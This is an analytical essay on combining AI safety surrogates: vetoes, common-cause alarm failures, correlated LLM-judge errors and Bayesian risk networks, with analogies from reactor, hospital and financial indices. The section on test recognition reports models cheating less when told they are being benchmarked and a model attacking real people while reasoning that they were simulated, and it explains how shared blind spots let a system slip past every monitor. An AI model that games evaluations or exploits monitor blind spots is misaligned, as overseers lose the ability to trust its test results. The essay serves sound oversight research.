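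Badly altered items can also distort the worst case, because one faulty version can determine a minimum, while its effect on an average is limited. A human rater who checked a sample judged that 83% of the alterations kept the original harm, but only 67% of those on manipulation did.

Even in the worst-case view, the team averages the lowest scores across items, then combines benchmarks and risks. Each step can hide a low score. For example, Google's worst-case score for weapons is 60.9, a B−, which is the average of 97.2 on a benchmark of direct requests for harm and 24.6 on a benchmark of requests for help specific enough to be useful in practice.

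The reversal that Lonkar proved possible occurs in the overall scores. In the worst-case view, xAI scores slightly higher than Z.ai overall (59.6 against 59.3) but lower on loss of control (60.2 against 65.0). Its better result on cyber offence makes up the difference. A reader who cared most about loss of control but looked only at the total would wrongly pick xAI.

The loss-of-control scores are themselves thin evidence. They come from a single benchmark of forced-choice questions, such as whether the model wants power or survival and whether it would side with other AI systems against people. The scores measure the model's propensities from its own statements and do not test whether anyone could stop it.

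Readers can bring in capability with a slider, which uses this formula:

score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is the model's result on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and *w* is a weight from 0 to 1 that the reader chooses. When *w* is 0, only behaviour counts, and when *w* is 1, only lack of capability counts. The formula is a weighted geometric mean of two quantities for which higher is safer, so a higher combined score also indicates a safer model.

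The composite score can still mask differences between models. Suppose one model has a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 60, and another has a safety score of 40 and a capability score of 10. With the weight *w* at 0.5, both get a composite score of 60. The first is capable and well behaved, while the second is weak and badly behaved, so they need different safeguards. Setting *w* to 0 gives them different scores, 90 and 40, but a trigger that fixes *w* at 0.5 would be met by both models or by neither.

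### Floors and vetoes

A floor is a minimum that a system must reach on one measure, however good its total is. When higher scores mean danger, the floor becomes a ceiling. A veto is a single surrogate's power to trigger action whatever the merged result says. Lonkar's acceptance rule combines a minimum total with a separate limit on each critical kind of error, and a system has to satisfy all of them. As a rule for halting AI models, it would be:

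Stop if the composite score is above its threshold OR any surrogate is above its own limit.

With a threshold of 0.45 for the average and a limit of 0.85 for each surrogate, the rule stops Models A and C by veto and Model B by its average. Only Model D continues. The average is still useful because it catches Model B, whose readings are all middling. But this works only if the individual limits are higher than the threshold for the average. An average cannot be above 0.45 unless at least one reading is, so with limits of 0.45 or lower, the average would never stop a model that the vetoes had missed.

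A veto also needs enough data. Lonkar compares each limit with the upper end of a confidence interval for the error rate instead of the measured rate. If *n* independent trials produce no errors, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). After 100 test runs without sabotage, the true rate could still be almost 3%. Showing that it is at most 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 clean runs. A developer who wanted 95% confidence in three such limits together, and divided the 5% chance of error equally among them, would need 4,093 clean runs for each. Runs that are small variations on one scenario are not independent, so they provide less assurance than the same number of independent runs.

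Vetoes add false alarms, as does any rule that triggers when any one of several conditions is met. If each of 13 vetoes wrongly fires on 1% of safe systems, independently of the others, together they would stop about 12% of safe systems. It therefore makes sense to reserve vetoes for a few surrogates and set their limits high.

A capability veto that triggered a halt would keep Model A off the market permanently, however well people supervised it. A veto that required a review or a second monitor would be easier to justify. Regulators and hospitals have both used limited vetoes like this.

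### A failure limit for reactor safety systems

US reactors have a composite score for emergency equipment, the Mitigating Systems Performance Index. It covers five systems at each reactor, including emergency power and cooling water. NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance* describes the rules for it as a joint product of the agency and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry body. In the version that NEI (2013) published, the index for each system is the sum of two parts, calculated over the previous 12 quarters:

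index = unavailability part + unreliability part

The first part estimates how much the risk of core damage has changed because the system was out of service for more or less time than an industry baseline. The second estimates how much that risk has changed because the system was more or less likely than the baseline to fail when operators need it. Because both parts are changes from a baseline, good availability can offset poor reliability. A component can also fail repeatedly without raising the index much if other equipment at the plant could do its job.

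The guideline therefore sets a separate limit on the number of component failures, based on how often the plant uses the equipment and for how long. The index and the limit together determine a colour:

| Colour | Condition |
|---|---|
| Green | Index at or below 10⁻⁶, and failures within the limit |
| White | Index above 10⁻⁶ but no higher than 10⁻⁵, or too many failures with an index at or below 10⁻⁶ |
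| Yellow | Index above 10⁻⁵ but no higher than 10⁻⁴ |
| Red | Index above 10⁻⁴ |

Too many failures can turn a green rating white, but not yellow or red. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) describes white as performance outside the normal range but still acceptable. A white rating may lead to closer oversight. The veto draws attention to a problem that is minor in the risk calculation, without rating it as severe.

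NEI's guideline also makes the veto visible. In its sample chart, the letters "PLE", for "performance limit exceeded", replace the number in a quarter with too many failures. The guideline doesn't let anyone dispute a result by producing a more accurate risk calculation, which is stricter than Regulatory Guide 1.174, where plant owners may argue that a calculation was too pessimistic.

NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results* describes a 12-month pilot at 20 reactor units of varying design, in which staff compared the index with existing indicators and inspection findings. The NRC and the industry adopted the index in April 2006, and the technical basis that took effect in January 2025 still includes the failure limit.

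An AI developer could copy the design by pairing its composite score with a simple count, such as the number of staged sabotage attempts that a monitor missed in the past three months. Too many misses would lead to closer testing even if the composite score had barely moved.

### A single extreme sign in hospital patients

British hospitals use a similar veto in the National Early Warning Score, which the Royal College of Physicians introduced in 2012 and revised as NEWS2 in 2017. Staff give a patient 0 to 3 points for each of six measurements: breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. They add 2 points if the patient is receiving oxygen. A total of 5 triggers an urgent response.

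A patient who takes 30 breaths a minute but is otherwise normal scores only 3, so the total would hide a dangerous sign. A score of 3 on any single measurement is therefore a second trigger.

Under NEWS2, this trigger calls for a milder response than a total of 5. The patient's own medical team reviews the case and decides whether to escalate it. The reactor rule similarly gives the veto less power than the index.

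A developer could treat Model C the same way, so that its oversight failure of 0.9 prompts a review of its monitoring even though its average is low. Before adopting such a veto, the developer could apply it to past models and count the extra reviews it would have caused.

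## Surrogates that move together

The error rates of the any-of-three, two-of-three and all-three rules came from assuming that the alarms err independently. But AI surrogates often have a common cause, meaning one underlying fact that moves several of them at once. A developer may then count that fact as several pieces of evidence and become too sure of the result. The same fact may also silence several alarms together, so the backups fail whenever the first alarm does.

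### One fact that silences three alarms

In the earlier invented example, 50 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, and each of three alarms catches 80% of the dangerous ones. Suppose that in 15% of the dangerous systems a single fact silences all three alarms, and that in the other 85% the alarms err independently. To still catch 80% overall, each alarm has to catch 0.8 / 0.85 = 94.1% of the dangerous systems in that second group.

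| Act if | Detection rate, independent alarms | Detection rate, common cause | Dangerous systems missed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm fires | 99.2% | 85.0% | 0.4 → 7.5 |
| At least two fire | 89.6% | 84.2% | 5.2 → 7.9 |
| All three fire | 51.2% | 70.9% | 24.4 → 14.6 |

The any-of-three rule loses the most when the alarms share a common cause of failure. If the alarms fail independently, the rule misses a system only when all three happen to fail, but a common cause can make them all fail together. When that cause is absent, the chance that all three miss is only about 1 in 5,000, so nearly every miss comes from the common cause.

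The two-of-three rule also misses the 15% of systems that silence all three alarms, but it makes up much of that loss on the other systems. Each alarm is now more reliable there, so at least two fire 99.0% of the time, compared with 89.6% before.

The all-three rule improves because the misses overlap. Each alarm misses 10 of the 50 dangerous systems, for a total of 30 misses, and a single miss is enough to stop the rule from flagging a system. If the alarms were independent, the 30 misses would fall on 24.4 systems. With the common cause, 22.5 of them fall on the same 7.5 systems, and the other 7.5 misses affect about 7.1 more.

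That improvement depends on each alarm's overall rate staying at 80%. Suppose instead that the developer measured the 80% on stand-ins in which the silencing fact never occurs, such as models trained to misbehave openly. The common cause then adds to the ordinary misses, so each alarm actually catches only 68% of dangerous systems, and the three rules catch 84.3%, 76.2% and 43.5%. Every rule gets worse, and the developer can't see this in its own test results.

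A common cause also makes a lone alarm weaker evidence of danger. If each alarm still catches 80% of dangerous systems and false alarms remain independent, exactly one alarm fires on 0.4 dangerous systems instead of 4.8, and on the same 230.85 safe ones. Acting on a lone alarm is better than waiting for a second only if a miss is more than about 556 times as bad as a false alarm, up from 48. The any-of-three rule raises as many false alarms as before but catches hardly any dangerous systems that two-of-three would miss.

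### The beta factor

Reliability engineers have the same problem with backup pumps and generators, which a single flood or maintenance error can disable together. A standard way to allow for it is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that disables all of its backups too. If each component fails with probability *Q*, the chance that all *n* fail is approximately:

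β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)^*n*

Here, an alarm fails when it misses a dangerous system. Each alarm in the example misses 20% of dangerous systems, and the common cause accounts for 15 of those 20 percentage points, so β is 0.75. The formula gives a probability of 0.15 + 0.05³, or 15.0%, that all three alarms miss the same dangerous system.

The first term doesn't contain *n*, so ten alarms with the same weakness would still miss 15% of dangerous systems. Even a small β matters when the backups are otherwise good. At β = 0.1, about 2.6% of dangerous systems would get past all three alarms, more than three times the 0.8% for independent alarms.

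The model assumes that a common cause affects every alarm or none, but some causes affect only part of a set. Suppose the fact silences the propensity and oversight alarms in 15% of dangerous systems and leaves the capability alarm alone. Any-of-three then catches 96.9%, because the capability alarm still catches most of the systems that silence the other two. Two-of-three catches only 82.8%. It can tolerate one failed alarm but not two, so it misses every system in the silenced 15%, however high the capability reading.

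### Three alarms, one piece of evidence

Common causes can also trigger false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a common cause triggers all three alarms in 5% of safe systems, while each alarm's overall false-alarm rate stays at 10%. For example, the three tests might share a grader that scores blunt wording as hostile. The false-alarm rate of the all-three rule would be 5.0%, up from 0.1% if the alarms were independent, and that of two-of-three would rise from 2.8% to 5.8%. The rate for any-of-three would fall from 27.1% to 19.2%, because the false alarms would overlap more often in the same systems.

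This is double counting, and it most affects people who take agreement as proof. If detections are still independent, all three alarms fire on 25.6 of the 50 dangerous systems. They also fire on 47.6 safe systems, compared with 0.95 if false alarms were independent. Someone who assumed independence would conclude that a system with three alarms has a 96% chance of being dangerous, when the actual chance is 35%.

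It is easy to assume, without noticing, that surrogates are independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that simpler risk models often treat their variables as independent or only weakly correlated. In their review of evidence, Uuk and colleagues judged eight properties relevant to loss of control one at a time, and say they did not model how the properties contribute jointly.

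### Benchmarks that follow capability

One likely common cause is general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared AI safety benchmarks with measures of general knowledge and reasoning across dozens of models. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with both general capability and training compute. A developer could therefore present a capability gain as a safety gain.

The paper's models are now old and its result concerns benchmarks available in 2024, so it doesn't show which of today's propensity tests have the same fault. Huang and colleagues later found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability but different failure rates, which suggests that some tests measure something other than capability. Before adopting a safety surrogate, anyone can repeat the original check by correlating the surrogate with a general capability score.

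When a safety benchmark is highly correlated with capability, averaging the two into a composite score can hide a large capability gain. If higher scores mean more danger on both scales, a more capable model scores higher on the capability metric and lower on the safety benchmark. Suppose a new model's capability score rises from 0.4 to 0.9, and its benchmark score falls from 0.6 to 0.1 only because of that gain. The average stays at 0.5 because the same increase in capability is counted twice, with opposite signs.

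One correction is to predict each model's safety score from its capability and keep only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. That difference shows whether a model behaves better or worse than others of similar ability. It helps separate propensity from capability, but it is unsuitable as the only measure because a whole generation of models could get worse together without any of them standing out.

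### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use language models to grade tests and to monitor other models. Using several, ideally from different companies, seems safer than using one, but how much safer depends on whether they make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they had neither in common. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of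 the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

A judge model that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer correct when another model gives it. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially related ones, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marks a right answer wrong when it conflicts with the judge's own.

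Their hiring simulation resembles an any-of-*n* rule with many alarms. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model picked at random. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.75^20, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview, but in the simulation about 20% got none. Some of that agreement is legitimate, since every firm should rank unsuitable applicants low. But a developer who treated 20 AI monitors as independent would greatly underestimate how many systems get past all of them.

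Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared error because two good judges agree often just by being right. If each is right 90% of the time and they err independently, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of yes-or-no verdicts. A measure called error consistency subtracts this expected agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means that the judges agree no more often than independent judges would, and a κ of 1 means that they always agree. Two independent judges who are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of verdicts. Judges with the same accuracy who agree on 94% have a κ of 0.12 / 0.18, or 0.67, so their agreement is much less reassuring than it seems.

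In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended the measure to multiple-choice questions. Their version counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. They had nine judge models grade the free-text answers of 39 models. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this reflects real accuracy, but the correlation stayed between 0.35 and 0.65 after they controlled for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

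Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. More capable judges still make fewer mistakes overall, but adding a second judge to catch the first one's errors helps less. The evidence comes from questions with known answers, and catching sabotage is a different task, so the size of the effect for monitors is uncertain.

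More recent work suggests that changing the type of judge may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative for scoring work against a list of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at high effort. A second decision model, from another vendor and built on a different base, shared errors with them on six of seven sets of graded work. Some of these apparent errors may come from the human ratings, since the raters sometimes disagreed with each other or followed unwritten conventions. The study could not separate those explanations from shared training.

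### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can score falsely low on propensity. Its oversight score could be falsely low too, because a monitor can't miss evasion that the model never attempts. If the model also hid its abilities, its capability score would fall as well, and all three families of surrogates would wrongly suggest that it was harmless.

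The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, reports that several properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind it, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. In one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Uuk and colleagues had rated this kind of awareness "weakly implausible" on evidence up to mid-2025, so such judgements can go out of date quickly.

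A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the idea. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 looked inside the model for signs that it treated a situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that 43% of the audit transcripts met that standard, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a developer can't correct the propensity score.

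*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tests Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. An alarm set at a 20% cheating rate would go off for Fable 5.2 without the line but not with it. Peralice did the work in a couple of days on one obviously artificial task and calls it very tentative.

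Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, contrary to the worry that models behave better when tested. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, and a wrong description moved the rate in the opposite direction from a correct one.

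The two results may be compatible, because the line in peralice's prompt revealed both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured. If so, the common cause to look for is the model's belief about what a test is for. That belief could make several surrogates raise false alarms together as easily as it could make them all miss a real risk. It would move surrogates together mainly when their tests reveal the same purpose, so building every test from one template would make the problem worse.

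During a hacking evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in cases where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, whatever the model's reasoning about simulation.

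This supports counting a bad result from a model that suspected a test, but treating a clean result from the same model as closer to a missing measurement. Under a rule that requires proof of safety, that clean result should not clear the model until the developer has evidence from another source.

### How many signals there really are

A developer can estimate how many independent signals a correlated set is worth. If *n* signals have errors of equal variance, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n* times the variance of one signal. For independent signals it would be 1/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of signals:

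effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

When the correlations differ between pairs, ρ is their average. Thirteen surrogates whose errors have an average correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones. If ρ stays at 0.3, adding more surrogates cannot raise that number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

In the common-cause example, any two alarms agree on 91% of dangerous systems, where independent alarms would agree on 68%. Their κ is 0.71, and for two alarms with the same detection rate κ equals the correlation between their errors. Three alarms are therefore equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.71), or about 1.2, independent alarms. The miss rates give a similar result. One alarm misses 20% of dangerous systems, and two independent alarms would both miss 4%. Two alarms in this example both miss 15%, which is much closer to the rate for a single alarm.

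The formula uses the correlation between the surrogates' errors, which can be very different from the correlation between their readings. Two perfect alarms would have readings with a correlation of 1, yet neither would ever be wrong. Two surrogates may also look unrelated across ordinary models and still fail together on the few models that detect that they are being tested. To estimate the correlation between errors, the developer needs cases with known answers, and should treat dangerous and safe cases separately because misses and false alarms can have different causes.

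Such cases are scarce. If a common cause affects 15% of dangerous systems and the developer has ten independent dangerous stand-ins, there is a 20% chance that it affects none of them. The alarms would then look more independent than they are, so an effective number of 2.8 is best read as "about three, perhaps fewer".

### One vote for each cause

A simpler remedy is to group surrogates that could all be wrong for the same reason and give each group one vote. Suppose a developer has five alarms, three of them propensity tests built on the same template, and halts a system when any three fire. The propensity tests can cause a halt by themselves, even if they all fire because of one quirk in the template. If the model recognises the template, none of them may fire, and the other two alarms can't cause a halt. If the propensity tests share one vote and a halt requires two votes out of three,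 they can't cause a halt alone, and the other two alarms can cause one without them.

The group still needs a rule for combining its surrogates' results into one vote. A majority suits repeated measurements of one quantity, but if the concern is that a model will hide its behaviour from most tests, one confirmed failure should be enough to decide the vote.

Correlations can suggest the groups, but a developer also has to think about causes that have not yet appeared in the data. These are some examples:

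| Common cause | Surrogates it could silence together | A signal that depends on it less |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises tests | Propensity tests, staged oversight tests, and capability tests if the model hides its abilities | Records of real use |
| One language model grades every test | Every surrogate with that grader | Direct checks of what the system did, such as which files it changed |
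| The monitor has the same blind spots as the system | Oversight metrics, and any record of real use that relies on the monitor | Network security logs, or people reviewing a random sample |

A surrogate can appear in more than one row, so the groups may overlap, and it is then impossible to give each group a single vote. The developer can still check each row separately. If one cause silences *m* of *n* alarms, a *k*-of-*n* rule can fire only if *n* − *m* is at least *k*. A two-of-three rule fails this check if one cause can silence two alarms.

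The last column matters more than the voting rule, because no voting rule can detect a dangerous system that every alarm misses. The three alarms in the earlier example all miss the same 15% of dangerous systems, so adding a fourth with the same weakness leaves the detection rate of an any-alarm rule at 85.0%. Adding an independent alarm that catches only 30% of dangerous systems raises it to 89.5%. If either new alarm has an independent false-alarm rate of 10%, it raises the rule's false-alarm rate from 27.1% to 34.4%. The independent alarm is therefore the better choice, even though developers who ranked the two by accuracy alone would choose the other.

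### A stress index that uses correlation

Economists at the European Central Bank took another approach to signals that move together. Holló, Kremer and Lo Duca (2012) designed the Composite Indicator of Systemic Stress, which combines 15 measures of financial stress into five subindices for different parts of the financial system. They borrowed the method that investors use to calculate the risk of a portfolio, in which assets that fall together are riskier than assets that fall at different times. The index at time *t* is:

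CISS_t = Σᵢ Σⱼ (*w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)(*w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ)ρᵢⱼ

Here *s*ᵢ is the stress in part *i* at that time, *w*ᵢ is its fixed weight, and ρᵢⱼ is the current correlation between parts *i* and *j*. The sum covers every pair, including each part paired with itself, where the correlation is 1.

For example, the index might have three equally weighted parts, each with a stress of 0.6. If the parts are uncorrelated, the index is 3 × 0.2² = 0.12. If every correlation is 0.5, it is 0.24. If every correlation is 1, it is 0.36, which is the square of the ordinary average and three times the uncorrelated value. *CISS of death* (Chavleishvili and Kremer, 2025) uses the same principle in a newer daily index, with correlations based on ranks.

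The bank's method gives correlated signals more weight, while correcting for double counting gives them less, because the correlation means something different in each case. Trouble in every market at once is worse for an economy than trouble in one, so the correlation is part of the danger. When three graders repeat one mistake, the correlation weakens the evidence without adding danger. The bank's method might suit conditions that do harm in combination, such as misbehaviour and monitoring failures that start rising together during a model's use. It would be a mistake to use it on three versions of one test.

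It also needs frequent readings. Markets produce new prices every day, while a developer may run a full set of safety tests only a few times for each model. Daily counts from real use, such as blocked actions and missed alerts, would be a better fit.

Critics doubt that the index gives enough warning even in finance. *ASRI* (2026), which proposes an index for cryptocurrency markets, compares a plain weighted average with a version of the bank's method and warns that this version may hide a gradual build-up of risk while correlations are still moderate. The economist Jon Danielsson, in *The ECB Systemic Risk Indicator*, objects that the bank's index peaked in December 2008, after the crisis had begun, and was close to its historical low in August 2017. He calls it too low before a crisis and too high after one. He argues that if regulators used it to decide how much spare capital banks must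 hold, they would let banks run capital down when they should be building it up.

A late peak would be worse for loss of control, because there may be no recovery to manage. The index also doesn't help when all the surrogates miss a risk together. If a model recognises its tests and all three readings fall to 0.1, the formula gives at most 0.01, even with every correlation at 1.

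## Combining signals through a probability model

Counts, averages and products combine readings using a formula that somebody chose. A developer can instead calculate the probability that a system is dangerous given all the readings, and act when that probability passes a threshold based on how bad each kind of error would be. This requires more inputs than a fixed rule, and for loss of control many of them are guesses.

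### How an alarm changes the odds

The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety. In the running example, 5% of systems are dangerous, so the odds before any test are 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability for a dangerous system divided by its probability for a safe one. Each alarm fires on 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, so firing has a likelihood ratio of 8. It stays silent on 20% of dangerous systems and 90% of safe ones, so silence has a ratio of 0.22.

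*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) uses the standard rule for combining such evidence:

odds after the tests = odds before × the likelihood ratio of each result

The rule is exact if the alarms err independently among dangerous systems and among safe ones. One alarm and two silences give 1/19 × 8 × 0.222 × 0.222 = 0.021, which is a probability of 2.0%. The other combinations work the same way:

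| Alarms that fire | Odds multiplied by | Probability of danger | Act if a miss is worse than a false alarm by a factor above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.011 | 0.06% | 1,731 |
| One | 0.40 | 2.0% | 48 |
| Two | 14.2 | 42.8% | 1.3 |
| Three | 512 | 96.4% | 0.04 |

A system that sets off only one of the three alarms is less likely to be dangerous than an untested one, because the two silent alarms outweigh the one that went off. *Split the Labor* (2026) gets the same result by adding the logarithms of likelihood ratios, and it also treats silence from an informed source as evidence against a claim.

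### When to act

Let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost R, and let P be the probability of danger. Doing nothing costs P × R on average, and acting costs 1 − P. Acting is therefore better when P × R is greater than 1 − P, which means when

P > 1 / (1 + R)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability exceeds 4.8%, which takes at least two alarms. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.99% and one alarm is enough. The earlier comparison of counting rules led to the same choices, but here the number of alarms follows from R, so nobody has to pick it.

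None of the counting rules matches the first row of the table, where a miss is more than 1,731 times as bad as a false alarm and the developer should act even when no alarm goes off. Someone who thinks of loss of control as human extinction might well set R that high. No result from these three alarms could then justify a release, and the developer would need better tests rather than a different rule.

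### Unequal and missing readings

A probability model leads to the same decisions as counting alarms when the alarms are independent and equally good, but it can lead to different ones when some alarms are better than others. Suppose 5% of systems are dangerous and three independent tests are run on each system. One strong test catches 40% of dangerous systems and flags 1% of safe ones, while two weak tests each catch 60% of dangerous systems and flag 30% of safe ones. If only the strong test fires, the probability of danger is 40.7%. If only the two weak tests fire, it is 11.3%. A rule that requires two of the three tests to fire would act on the second system and let the first continue, even though the first is more likely to be dangerous.

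The method can also use how far a reading is past its threshold. If readings follow the bell curves assumed earlier, a reading exactly at the threshold multiplies the odds by 1.6, and one that is a standard deviation higher multiplies them by 13. The figure of 8 is the ratio for all readings past the threshold taken together. A reading just short of the threshold also multiplies the odds by almost 1.6, so it is mild evidence of danger, although a counting rule would record it as no alarm.

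A test that nobody ran gets a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the probability unchanged, whereas a silent test gets 0.22. One alarm, one silent test and one missing test give a probability of 8.6%, compared with 2.0% if the third test had been silent. This assumes that the reason the test is missing is unrelated to the risk. If developers tend to skip tests they expect to fail, a missing test is itself evidence of danger.

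### When two alarms share a source

Multiplying the ratios double counts any fact that set off more than one alarm. Suppose two alarms go off because the same grader misread the same transcripts, and the third does not. The two alarms should then count as a single factor of 8, which lowers the probability from 42.8% to 8.6%, the same as without the second test.

That correction is exact only if one alarm is a copy of the other. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both among dangerous systems and among safe ones, the probability is 17.9%. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate the effect of partial dependence on three agreeing reports from one source, each right 65% of the time. The three count as 3.0 independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 at 0.6 and 1.0 if they are copies.

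Telling a language model to count each source once when it weighs the evidence makes sense only if the developer already knows that the reports largely repeat each other. Shao and colleagues tried this instruction on four models, using 2,976 invented cases with a known correct probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it almost perfectly in all 744 cases where the reports were independent, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent, but better when they were copies.

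Reassuring evidence can share a source too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) imagines ten research papers that each suggest a new AI system is not scheming, but that all depend on one assumption about how such systems behave. In an illustration with invented numbers, the chance of scheming starts at 5% and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are treated as independent, the ten together reduce the chance to 0.005%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and the papers would then look reassuring whether or not the system was scheming, the chance of scheming is about 0.5%, a hundred times higher. Further papers with the same assumption would barely lower it.

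### A small network

A Bayesian network represents such connections as a diagram. Each node is a quantity that can take several values, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probabilities of the second. Every node has a table of these probabilities. When someone enters a test result, software recalculates the probabilities of all the other nodes.

A network for the three families of surrogate could have three nodes for a system's true condition: high capability, bad propensity and oversight failure. Arrows run from all three to a fourth node, a serious loss-of-control incident within a year. Another arrow runs from capability to oversight failure, because a more capable system is harder to monitor. Each condition also has an arrow to its own alarm, since the developer sees only the alarms. The tables, with invented numbers, are:

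| Node | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| High capability | 40% |
| Bad propensity | 20% |
| Oversight failure | 50% if capability is high, 20% if not |
| Serious incident | 30% if all three conditions hold; 2% if capability is high and oversight fails but propensity is good; 0.1% otherwise |
| Each alarm | 80% if its condition holds, 10% if not |

The probability of an incident is 1.6% before any test and rises to about 17% if all three alarms fire. The 2% entry covers accidents without any bad motive.

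Suppose the capability alarm fires, which raises the probability of an incident to 3.3%, and the propensity and oversight alarms stay silent, which lowers it to 0.6%. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 0.99%, so the developer can proceed. But both alarms may be silent because the system recognised the tests. The developer can add a node for this possibility, give it a 30% probability, and draw arrows from it to both alarms. If the system did recognise the tests, each of these alarms fires only 10% of the time, whatever the system is really like. The same three results now give a 1.8% probability of an incident, so the developer should act. The probability that the system recognised the tests also rises, from 30% to 44%, because both alarms are more likely to stay silent if it did.

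The network's 17% is a probability, whereas the highest score that Huang and colleagues found, 0.17, is only a product of average test scores.

### A network for setting thresholds

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose such networks for deciding when an AI system's risk has become intolerable. They object that most companies' thresholds for hacking describe what a model can do but leave out who would use it and against what defences. Their network would combine test results, incident data and expert opinion into probabilities that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable. Policymakers would still have to decide which probability leads to which action.

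Jackson and colleagues sketch an example network for phishing (sending deceptive messages to steal information). One node is how well the AI system writes, another is how well email filters work, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The example doesn't estimate the risk of any real model. The team found plenty of published information for small networks of this kind, but no standard method for turning a test score into a probability.

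When there is little data, one suggestion is to treat an expert's opinion as an imaginary data set. If an expert says that a monitor misses 10% of sabotage, for example, the modellers might count this as 2 misses in 20 trials. If the monitor then misses 4 of 10 staged attempts, the combined estimate is 6 in 30, or 20%. The choice of 20 imaginary trials is also a judgement, and it determines how quickly real results move the estimate away from the expert's 10%.

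### Estimates built from scenarios

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from a specific chain of events, such as a criminal group attacking a small company. They estimate how many groups would try, how often, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack would do. They make these estimates first for attackers without AI, then for attackers with AI systems of increasing ability.

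In the second stage, the team orders a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and asks experts how likely the attacker would be to succeed at a given step if an AI system could do every task up to a certain point. Experts answer for about five levels of difficulty, each time giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discuss their answers and may revise them. Once the team has this mapping, it can convert a new model's benchmark score directly into an estimate for each step.

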